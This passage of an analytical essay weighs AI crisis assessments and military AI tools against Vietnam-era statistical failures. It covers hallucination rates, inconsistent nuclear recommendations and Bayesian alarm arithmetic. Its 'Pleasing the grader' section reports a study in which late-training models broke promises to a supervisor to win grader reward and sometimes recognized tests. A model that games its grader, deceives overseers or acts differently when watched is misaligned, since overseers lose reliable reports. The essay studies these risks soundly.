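Payne's games contain a small example of this problem. The models predicted each other's moves, often fairly accurately while the opponent behaved as it had before. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. On the next turn, Gemini cited that record and predicted a full-scale conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. Payne describes another game as a similar failure, but in that game Gemini predicted a nuclear threat and GPT-5.2 chose its final nuclear warning, so Gemini was nearly right about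 the decision. The accident rule then turned the warning into a war.

A government planning an attack will try to hide it and may plant false evidence. Few of the people and companies in ordinary forecasting questions do this.

Finding out whether a crisis system was any good would also take a very long time. If the true chance of war after an alert were 8 percent instead of 14, analysts would need roughly 200 comparable alerts to establish this with ordinary statistical confidence. The president can also choose only one of the three options on the page. Nobody will learn what the other two would have led to, so nobody can check most of the page's figures against outcomes.

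A tie with professionals also does not show how accurate the figures are, because on a hard enough question the best person and the best machine could both be close to useless. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record on easy questions, such as whether the sun will rise, is unimpressive, so contests can only compare forecasters with one another.

Human advisers have the same problem, since no analyst has lived through 200 nuclear crises. Most of the generals in Kinnard's survey gave the South Vietnamese army a better than even chance the year before it collapsed. A leader who rejects an AI system's estimate because the system has no record in such crises has equally good reason to reject an experienced adviser's. Unlike most advisers, the AI system has at least been scored on other questions.

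### Guessing when it does not know

A forecaster has to give some probability, but an analyst asked for a fact can say that the answer is unknown. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models do this. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions in many fields and penalizes wrong answers. The firm defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

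The firm's results from October and November 2026 vary widely between leading models. At maximum effort, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on 50 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 11 percent, and its Gemini 4 Argon on 4 percent.

A low rate alone does not make a model a good analyst. In one version of the firm's ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably knows very little, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. A reader needs to know how many of the answers a model gives are wrong, which depends on how much the model knows as well as how often it guesses. The next table illustrates this with invented figures for 100 questions.

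| | Model that knows more but guesses often | Model that knows less but rarely guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 40 |
| Share of the remaining questions it guesses at | 50% | 10% |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 6 |
| Questions it leaves unanswered | 20 | 54 |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 25% | 13% |

The model on the left would do better on an ordinary exam. A president might prefer the one on the right, because the staff can see from a blank what they still have to find out, while a wrong answer about a missile's range looks just like a correct one. Access to intelligence files would reduce the number of facts a model has to recall, but would not help with facts that nobody has collected.

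### The same question, a different answer

Jensen and colleagues asked every model each question five times, with the options in a random order. The recommendations often changed even when the wording stayed the same.

| Model | Escalation questions with the same answer all five times | Questions with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
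| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Requiring five identical answers sets a strict standard. A model that gave its usual answer 85 percent of the time would meet it on only 44 percent of questions. The test also has no human comparison, and experts might contradict themselves too if they couldn't remember their earlier answers.

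The last column is more worrying because, for about a quarter of the questions, an aide who ran the model once might have brought the president a recommendation to threaten or use nuclear weapons, while an aide who ran it again might not have. One remedy is to run the model many times and report the spread of its answers. A wide spread would show the president that no single answer was reliable, but a narrow one would not mean the answers were right. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

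Answers also changed with the country the model was advising. Across the eight models, 31 percent of the recommendations to North Korea involved threatening or using nuclear weapons, compared with 10 percent of those to the United States. This difference is not necessarily a fault, because countries have different nuclear policies. A quarter of the written answers for China that Jensen and colleagues examined cited the country's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

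Some other differences are harder to defend. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same board game scenario in four languages. Only one side had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of its English runs and 17 percent of its Japanese ones.

Touchent then tried a version in which the model's side was already winning, so it didn't need to launch. The model launched 40 percent of the time with the ordinary English prompt, 93 percent when also told to do all its reasoning in English, and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese instead. Five of the nine models launched in most of their runs whatever the language, as expected in a game where launching always wins. The study is therefore a poor guide to what a model would advise in a real crisis, but it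 is good evidence that an instruction unrelated to the strategy can change the advice.

Some newer models still have this problem. In an informal test, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) described an enemy about to fire on a city and kill 1,000 civilians. The model could stop the attack only by ordering a strike that would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 10 of 12 runs when it acted for the United States against China, but never when it acted for China against the United States, although only the names had changed. Twelve runs is a small number, but a difference of 10 to 0 is very unlikely to be chance. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the same pattern, so a buyer would have to test the specific model it planned to use.

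*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) found that five earlier models were also inconsistent when they answered in their own words instead of by multiple choice, and that their answers differed in substance as well as phrasing. The models were more consistent when asked how to respond to a specific incident, perhaps because fewer responses then made sense. A president's staff might get more consistent answers by asking narrow questions instead of "What should we do?"

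### Pleasing the grader

The errors described so far had no particular direction. An assessment biased toward what its reader hopes to hear would be more like MACV's reports. AI researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

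In training, a grader, often an automated one, scores a model's answers, and the model learns to produce whatever scores well. It may learn to do the task properly or to work out what the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell them apart.

Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents that reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

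| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behavior largely followed its prediction of what the grader would reward, even when that went against the wishes of the company's leaders. OpenAI did not release this version, and safety training might have reduced the effect. Still, the gap grew during the kind of training developers use to make models more capable.

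Højmark and colleagues did not rely on telling the models in the prompt what the grader wanted, because models sometimes recognize this as a test. In one example, the newer GPT-5.5 recognized the test and sided with the user. Crisis simulations have the same problem, since a model that recognizes a simulation may behave differently in a real crisis.

The harm that reward-seeking would do to a crisis assessment depends on how developers grade such assessments in training. If they score forecasts against what later happened, a model can score well only by being accurate. Crises provide few outcomes to score against, so developers would probably have to rely on people's judgments of an assessment's quality. The model might then learn to produce what those people find convincing, such as firm conclusions and reasons that look thorough. It would not necessarily flatter the president, whose opinion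 may have played no part in its training.

Before relying on an AI system, a government could test it for flattery by giving it the same intelligence twice, once with a note that the president favors a strike and once with a note that the president opposes one. The estimated chance that the rival will attack should be the same both times.

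## Military AI systems in use or on trial

The American military uses AI to find targets, summarize intelligence and draft plans. Officials have published much more about how fast these systems work and how many people use them than about how often they are right.

### Maven

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to help analysts cope with the volume of drone video and satellite images. It has since split into two systems, according to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs NGA Maven, whose models detect objects in images and video. The Pentagon's AI office runs the Maven Smart System, a platform from the company Palantir that combines many kinds of military data.

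American forces used the Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command ran Anthropic's language model Claude through it. The Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told a House committee that Maven and a related data platform had "enabled U.S. forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks, and had shortened the time needed to hit them. That total doesn't show how many targets were mistakes, which would be about 130 at an error rate of 1 percent and 650 at 5 percent.

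Use of Maven is spreading. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO declared its own version fully operational in August, and some 550 people have used it in exercises at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026, *Strategy and AI, Part I*). In the United States, the AI chief said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). That probably saves a lot of trouble, but it also leaves fewer separate systems that might give different answers.

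NGA labels some of its geospatial intelligence (GEOINT) "machine-generated GEOINT". Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directed the agency in 2025, said the label shows whether a machine analyzed the image or only sent out the result. A reader therefore learns what the machine did, but not necessarily how likely it is to be wrong. Public accounts do not make clear whether Maven's users see a confidence score beside each detection.

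The agency does check AI models. In a May 2025 speech, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) announced that it had accredited two under a new program of standards, one that NGA Maven uses and one that a partner in the intelligence community developed. But most of the achievements he listed were about speed and scale. NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, more than twice as many as in January. With the help of both Mavens, a team of 20 had matched the efficiency of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Whitworth said nothing in targeting was more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants, and then said the best way to measure the year was "how quickly you're running inference and getting to that conclusion or prediction". Inference means running a trained model on new data, and its speed doesn't show whether the model has mistaken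 a bus for a troop carrier.

Speed is valuable when a target may move within minutes, but it also limits how much people can check. Whitworth described an Army goal of a thousand "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a 20-person team split them equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil gives Pentagon staff access to commercial chatbots, including versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. It launched in December 2025 and had 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Most use it for office work, such as summarizing meetings and drafting job descriptions. The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reports an official's claim that staff can write a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. It adds that the Pentagon has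 disclosed no error rates or other measures of accuracy.

The number of users is weak evidence that the tool is good, partly because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the whole department to use it. "I expect every member of the department to log in," he wrote in a message that Joint Base San Antonio published. The tool shows users a reminder to double-check everything it produces.

One official, Deputy Assistant Secretary Jacob Glassman, did offer evidence of quality. He had asked a short-staffed team to write a report for Congress with GenAI.mil, and a week later the team told him it was "the best report we've written in the past five years", Fortune (2026) reported in June. He did not identify the report, and the team was judging its own work.

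Staff have also built more than 100,000 semi-autonomous agents on the platform, some of which draft after-action reports. American commanders' reports in 1966 left most enemy losses unexplained, but the Systems Analysis Office could see that the information was missing. An AI draft might replace such missing information with a plausible account of the fighting, unless the officer who signs it makes sure the report still shows what is unknown.

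### Tools that propose plans

Other systems write options for commanders, so they are closer to the president's imaginary page. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) reports that Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into "clearly presented options" within seconds. The Pentagon says Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own.

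Thunderforge is for slower planning at the headquarters responsible for the Pacific and Europe. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025), its sponsors wanted software that drafts operations plans, runs them through automated wargames and compares their advantages, disadvantages and risks. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* reports that the system's agents also criticize plans written by people and point out weaknesses the planners missed. These criticisms could support dissent if the planners have to answer them.

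The main published result for Thunderforge is that planning teams finished their analysis 36 percent faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, attributes the test to "a leading defense research organization" without naming it. The same figure is in the headline of *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement by Scale AI, the company building Thunderforge. Until someone publishes the test, the result is best treated as a sales claim.

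The Air Force has disclosed more about its DASH trials, in which companies had two weeks to build planning tools. In the second trial, in 2025, the tools wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff needed about 16 minutes for three. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), some of the AI plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

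*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the U.S. Air Force's own account, reports that the tools were about as accurate as people. It also reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. In one case, 70 percent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent. Of 300 options, 90 would be bad at the first rate and 30 at a rate of 90 percent, more than a commander with minutes to spare could look for.

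The third trial produced the most widely quoted result. The best AI tool's plans were 97 percent "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent for the human plans, which took about 19 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) lists several reasons for caution:

- The 97 percent came from the best of six companies' tools, and that company had cleaned up all the data beforehand.
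- The people were mostly air specialists facing unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data.
- Writing options was only one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces could carry out. If a tool did each step correctly 97 percent of the time, and errors were independent, it would get all 13 right only 67 percent of the time.

*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) explains that "viable" in this trial essentially meant that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces. A viable plan would not necessarily defeat an enemy who reacted to it. The colonel in charge said none of the six tools was ready for operational use. The trial is still better evidence than a count of users, because someone graded the plans and compared them with human work.

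Richards and Arrington note some of these limits. They think AI should reduce the number of headquarters staff who produce information, but not the number who coordinate it and answer for it. They warn that a staff cut too far could break down under the stress of combat. Such a staff would also have fewer people able to write an independent estimate before seeing the AI's.

### COA-GPT, step by step

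The Army Research Laboratory has published the design of COA-GPT, an experimental planner, including the instructions it is given. "COA" stands for course of action, the military term for a possible plan. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested the planner in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. An American force of 16 units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side.

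1. **Input.** The planner receives the mission, a description of the terrain, and a list giving the type and exact position of every unit on both sides. It also gets a few sentences of military doctrine.
2. **Generation.** A language model, GPT-4 Turbo in the text-only version, writes one or more plans. Each has a name, a summary of the strategy and one command for every friendly unit, either to attack a particular enemy or to move somewhere and fight whatever is in the way.
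3. **Choice.** A person picks a plan and asks for changes in ordinary language, such as sending both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft.
4. **Scoring.** Once the person approves the plan, the game plays it out several times and reports a score and the losses on each side.

The model does not rank its plans or give their chances of success. It also does not adjust them to raise the score, which is calculated only after a person approves a plan. But its instructions require each summary to explain why the plan is feasible, acceptable and suited to the mission, so a bad plan comes with the same kind of justification as a good one. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers trusted longer explanations more, even though length did not indicate accuracy.

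A plan earns 10 points for each unit that advances over a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. It loses 10 for each friendly unit lost and 10 for each one that retreats across a bridge. The next table compares two invented outcomes.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly units that cross | 16 | 16 |
| Enemy units destroyed | 14 | 8 |
| Friendly units lost | 8 | 2 |
| Score | 220 | 220 |

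Plan A loses half the force and Plan B loses an eighth, but they get the same score. A commander who had to fight another battle the next day would care a great deal about the difference. The score also counts a tank company and a scout unit equally, which is cruder than the firepower index that Stockfisch criticized. The published rules give no separate points for seizing the objective, and they leave out civilians, ammunition and how long the operation takes. The planner has everyone's location, so there is no uncertainty about where the enemy is.

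Without human help, the text-only version of COA-GPT scored higher on average than earlier AI methods, which had needed extensive training. After two rounds of human feedback, the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's average. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods did, while the expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. A leader given only the total score would not have known about these losses. Goecks and Waytowich suggest the losses were higher because COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start, whereas the expert could react throughout.

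The evidence is also limited, because each version's 50 runs came from only five plans, each run ten times. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so repeating a plan adds little. The enemy waited in fixed positions, apart from one aviation unit on a set patrol. Goecks and Waytowich want future simulations to include an enemy commander with intentions, which are mainly what an assessment of a crisis has to judge.

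In July 2026 the laboratory took COA-GPT to a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) emphasizes that the software could cut planning "from days or hours to seconds". It gives no figures on the quality of the plans. The laboratory also intends to study which skills human planners will need. Researchers can swap the software's components without rebuilding it, but tests of closely related language models have shown that a new model may give different advice, so earlier test results would not automatically apply.

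### Testing rules and nuclear policy

A Senate committee proposed stronger checks in June 2026, in its draft of the annual defense bill. The bill would require the Pentagon to record how its systems select targets and to set up a repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the systems work against enemies who adapt. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

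The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets. Existing commitments vary in how much they cover. The source for most of those below is the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, and the 2025 law is U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*.

| Source | What people must control or take part in |
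|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| United States and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US defense law for fiscal year 2025 | Actions "in execution of decisions by the President" |
| India, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| United States, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions, in all cases |
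| Russia, 2026 | Human judgment must play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |

The word "informing" matters most for an AI crisis assessment because it covers the advice as well as the order, but it does not keep AI out of the advice. An officer who read an AI system's estimate of an attack and passed it to the president would arguably satisfy the policy, even with no way to check the estimate. The governments have not agreed on definitions that would settle this. The 2025 law also describes opportunities to use AI in securing early-warning networks, and Air Force and Space Force officials told TWZ that AI could speed up nuclear decision-making.

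In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Two months earlier, witnesses had told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

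### Has an AI assessment reached a president in a crisis?

No public account appears to describe a head of government receiving an AI system's judgment of an adversary's intentions during a crisis. The closest evidence is Whitworth's explanation of NGA's label. He said that commanders, the secretary of defense and the president needed to know when a machine had produced what they were looking at, so that they could ask more questions. This suggests that such products reach the White House, or that the agency expects them to. But they come from analyzing images, and counting launchers outside their shelters is a different task from judging whether an adversary intends to fire them.

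The lack of a public case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Governments classify crisis briefings, and the public learned of the dispute over enemy strength in Vietnam only because someone leaked documents. An AI estimate could also reach a president without anyone at the meeting knowing that an AI had produced it. An analyst might ask a chatbot for the odds of an attack, find the answer sensible and put it in a briefing under the agency's name. The estimate would not carry NGA's label, and a historian reading the file decades later could not tell where the number came from.

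## Where the Vietnam comparison holds for AI crisis assessments and where it fails

There is no public case of an AI assessment reaching a president in a crisis, so people who worry about such advice have to argue from older cases. Several writers have chosen Vietnam, though they draw different lessons from it.

Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, gives the fullest version of the comparison in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, likening the body count to the enemy losses that the experimental planner COA-GPT reports for each plan. A plan that destroys the most enemy units may look best even if it kills civilians or misses a maneuver that would have avoided most of the fighting. The scoring also leaves out what the enemy and the population want. Gallitelli fears that commanders will mistake the score for an objective judgment and underestimate whatever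 it omits, but grants that COA-GPT can produce dozens of plans when a human staff has time to compare only two or three.

COA-GPT's score omits the enemy's will, as the body count did in Vietnam. But many body counts were also false, because the officers who supplied them gained from high numbers. The comparison fails there, because a video game counts the destroyed units for COA-GPT, so the count doesn't depend on someone who gains from inflating it. COA-GPT also plans battles, which is a different task from judging whether a rival government intends to start one.

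Pimentel (2025) argues more broadly that McNamara "mistook legibility for understanding", where legibility means reducing the world to things officials can measure and manage. Pimentel sees the same mistake in Iraq, Afghanistan, school testing and carbon accounting, but hardly discusses AI. As a remedy, Pimentel recommends "not more data, but deeper discernment" from leaders. Discernment has a mixed record too, as the generals' misplaced hopes for the South Vietnamese army showed.

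DeWees (2018), in *Modern Solution, Ancient Problem*, also starts from Vietnam but recommends AI. DeWees, then an Air Force captain, argues that officers rarely ask what effect an attack had, because it is easier to ask what effect they or their bosses wanted. People also tend to overestimate how much fear an attack will cause and underestimate the anger. A program trained to detect fear in voices would not change its measurements to please a commander. DeWees's argument fairly describes what went wrong when Gouré reported that bombing was wearing down the Viet Cong. But fear in a voice is only another proxy for what someone will do, since a frightened villager may still join the guerrillas.

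The 2026 war with Iran has revived the comparison. American forces had struck 6,000 targets by March 12, and on ChinaTalk's *Iran*, Shashank Joshi of The Economist likened the running tally to the body count, a comparison he credited to the nuclear expert James Acton. The tally measured American activity rather than its results. It more than doubled by early April, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Yet *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

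That is a close parallel to Vietnam, but it is weak evidence about AI advice. The Maven system helped find the targets, but nothing public indicates that it or any other AI system advised leaders that striking them would make Iran give in. People seem to have drawn that conclusion themselves. They also had better measures available, since Joshi credited the campaign with sharply reducing Iran's missile launches.

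### How precedents mislead

Historical comparisons partly shaped the decision to send American troops to Vietnam. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examines how officials in 1965 used the Korean War, the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu and the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. These analogies helped them decide what kind of situation they faced, what was at stake and what to do. They also helped officials judge whether a policy would work, whether it was morally right and what could go wrong.

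In Khong's view, Korea was the most influential precedent. It made Vietnam look like another communist invasion from the north that American troops could stop. The memory of China's entry into that war also favored gradual escalation over an all-out attack. Khong argues that officials tend to pick precedents for their surface resemblance and then hold on to them when someone points out the differences. George Ball pointed out that in Korea the United States had answered an open invasion and had the backing of the United Nations, and that neither was true in Vietnam.

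Comparing AI advice to McNamara can mislead in the same way. The comparison makes AI advice look like another case of leaders believing bad statistics, and it suggests that they should trust human judgment instead. History News Network calls comparisons between Vietnam and Afghanistan "fraught with peril", especially when people use one war to prove a point about the other.

Khong's account also weakens the idea that numbers were especially dangerous. If a comparison with Korea helped persuade officials to go to war, removing the figures from their briefings would not have cured their overconfidence. A language model could give a president a dozen such comparisons in seconds.

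### Less time, and no career to protect

MACV's figures built up over years, which gave critics time to find the errors. After the fuel strikes of 1966, the CIA and the DIA needed about two months to establish that North Vietnam was not running short of fuel. A president who had two hours to decide could not wait for such a check.

The Iran war shows what can go wrong when forces move fast. On its first day, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to O'Connor. The Pentagon has not released its findings. Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, blames data from before the school opened, which nobody checked against recent satellite images. He calculates that about 500 strikes a day left just under three minutes to consider each target, but this assumes one team handled them all in turn. Ten teams working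 at the same time would have had nearly half an hour for each target, so we can't tell much from the average about how long anyone spent on the school.

A short crisis removes one of the problems seen in Vietnam, because officers need time to learn which numbers bring promotion. It also took months of bad scores and repeated bombing to drive a hamlet into the enemy's hands. But the lack of time makes the danger greater overall, because an AI system can bring old errors into a crisis and people may not be able to correct them before the leader decides.

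The danger is also smaller because an AI system has no promotion to win, but the staff who use it still do. Suppose a model recommends a strike in one run out of five. An officer who wants that answer and runs the model five times has a 67 percent chance of getting it at least once, and can then delete the other runs. Just Security describes a similar temptation in bomb damage assessments, where officials who want to declare success may slant or disregard the intelligence.

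The model may also have learned to please someone, as the late version of OpenAI's o3 did. However, a government can test a model for flattery before relying on it, which it could not have done with General Westmoreland.

### Prose in place of counts

An AI assessment can cover things that the monthly forms in Vietnam left out, such as a rival leader's domestic troubles or the history of a border. Gallitelli's complaint about missing human factors therefore applies to COA-GPT's score but much less to a written assessment. In this respect, AI makes numbers less likely to displace other knowledge.

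It also makes weak judgments more persuasive, since readers tend to trust a longer explanation whether or not it is right. Errors are often easier to find in a table than in an essay. Arthur Goldberg needed only subtraction to find the contradiction in MACV's figures, and he would have had a harder time finding one in three fluent paragraphs about the enemy's declining morale.

### Fewer rivals, and an enemy who can practice

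During the Vietnam War, the CIA, INR, MACV and the Systems Analysis Office had different staffs and different reasons to be wrong. Their disputes produced most of the evidence against the official story. If they had all relied on one AI model, they might have agreed on the same wrong assessment.

Suppose five agencies are each wrong about a yes-or-no question 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6 percent of the time. If all five copy their answer from a model that is wrong 20 percent of the time, the majority is wrong as often as the model, and the president sees all five agree.

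This makes the danger larger, though a government can reduce it fairly cheaply by buying several models. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, different companies' models often gave different advice. They may still share some errors, because companies train them on much of the same text. Competing assessments also did not guarantee a good result in Vietnam, as the dispute over enemy strength showed.

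The enemy in Vietnam mostly hid, but a modern rival could also plant evidence for an AI system to find. No one could practice deceiving a human analyst like George Carver beforehand, but many of the Pentagon's chatbots are versions of commercial products, so a rival could buy access to a similar model and test false reports on it until one worked.

AI can also help expose deception. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a study for the US Army War College, imagines a system that flags odd spacing among armored vehicles. Soldiers suspect the vehicles are a feint, or a screen for something more valuable, and have the model search for radio signals and supply trucks that would support either explanation. A rival would then have to fake the signals and trucks too. But such a search takes time, and a system may miss a trick if nobody asks it to look for one. On balance, deception probably makes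 AI advice more dangerous than MACV's figures were.

### Which judgments anyone can score

Nobody scored MACV's figures as forecasts at the time, whereas AI systems now have a record in public forecasting tournaments. This is the clearest way in which AI advice is safer, because a leader can learn something about that record before the crisis begins.

The record covers some kinds of questions much better than others. In War on the Rocks' *Are We Winning Yet?*, Mark Stout, a historian of intelligence, distinguishes secrets, which have a factual answer that someone is hiding, from mysteries, which have no answer yet. The location of a rival's missiles is a secret, while what the rival will do next week is a mystery, partly because it depends on what the president does first. Pfaff adds that judgments of an enemy's intentions may remain disputed even afterwards. If American forces go on alert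 and no attack comes, the alert may have deterred the rival, or the rival may never have planned to attack.

Stout thinks governments were wrong to treat "Are we winning?" as a secret that more data would reveal. In 2009 a colleague was offered a drive with 47 terabytes of data on the war in Afghanistan. Stout thinks anyone could use that much data to build a convincing case for almost anything. Stout would rather rely on outside experts with unusual insight, even if they cannot explain how they reached their conclusions. But experts who cannot explain their reasoning are as hard to check as an opaque AI model, and few of them have published a score for their accuracy.

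Being able to score AI advice helps only if somebody scores it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

### What an alarm means

Even an accurate score can mislead a leader who doesn't know what it measures. Suppose an AI warning system examines unexplained incidents, such as a rival moving its missile launchers. It raises an alarm for 95 percent of the incidents that lead to an attack and for 1 percent of those that don't. One incident in 1,000 leads to an attack.

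In 100,000 incidents there would be 100 attacks, and the system would catch 95 of them. It would also give 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 incidents. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms would be real, so an alarm means about a 9 percent chance of attack.

A president who heard only that the system "catches 95 percent of attacks" could easily take this for a 95 percent chance of war, when the actual chance is nine percent. That is still worrying, since it is 87 times the chance before the alarm. It might justify calling in more analysts or moving aircraft to safety, but it would not justify striking first.

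The answer depends heavily on how likely an attack was to begin with, which statisticians call the prior:

| Chance of attack before the system's verdict | Chance after an alarm | Chance if there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | About 1 in 180 |

The system performs equally well in every row. A single figure on the president's page would hide the prior, just as a body count meant little without the enemy's total strength. If this system had produced the 30 percent on the imaginary page, someone must have assumed that about 1 such incident in 220 leads to an attack. Given the same alarm, an adviser who thought 1 in 1,000 was right should put the chance of an attack at 9 percent, and one who thought the crisis had raised the odds to 1 in 50 should put it at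 66 percent.

There have been too few attacks of this kind to base the prior on past cases, so choosing it requires a judgment about the adversary. Enthoven thought that sort of judgment belonged to the leader. The page should therefore show the prior and who chose it.

The same arithmetic shows why independent sources matter. With a starting chance of attack of 1 in 1,000, a second alarm from an equally accurate system raises the chance from 9 percent to 90 percent if the two systems' errors are independent. If the second system runs the same model on the same satellite images, its alarm barely changes that chance, though an aide could still truthfully report that "two systems agree."

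A rival could exploit this too. If its decoys raised the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 10 percent, an alarm would mean less than a 1 percent chance of attack. The Americans would then have good reason to ignore most alarms, including one set off by a real attack.

### Afghanistan

The American war in Afghanistan, from 2001 to 2021, helps test whether the Vietnam pattern was unique to McNamara's time. Congress created a special inspector general for the reconstruction, SIGAR, whose staff interviewed hundreds of the people involved.

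Many of the problems SIGAR found in Afghanistan resembled those in Vietnam. According to its *What We Need to Learn* (2021), agencies relied too heavily on quantitative indicators, and "precision is often a façade". It was easier to count schools than to find out whether children were learning in them. Money was easiest to count, so spending it often became the main measure of success. In Helmand Province, public works programs paid so well that some teachers quit to become day laborers. A business in Kandahar sold contractors photographs with false location data so they could claim to have finished projects. An AI system that summarized the project files might have relied on those photographs and reported the projects as finished.

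The military had similar incentives. SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) notes that after the Pentagon called money a "weapons system" in 2009, superiors often judged commanders by how much of their project funds they spent. Campbell, Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect this distortion.

There is less support for the idea that numbers pushed out other kinds of knowledge. Agencies sometimes censored evaluations that pointed to politically awkward mistakes in strategy. USAID, the foreign aid agency, asked for the word "mafia" to be removed from a description of high-level corruption. It objected to what the word meant, and might also have objected to a statistic with the same message.

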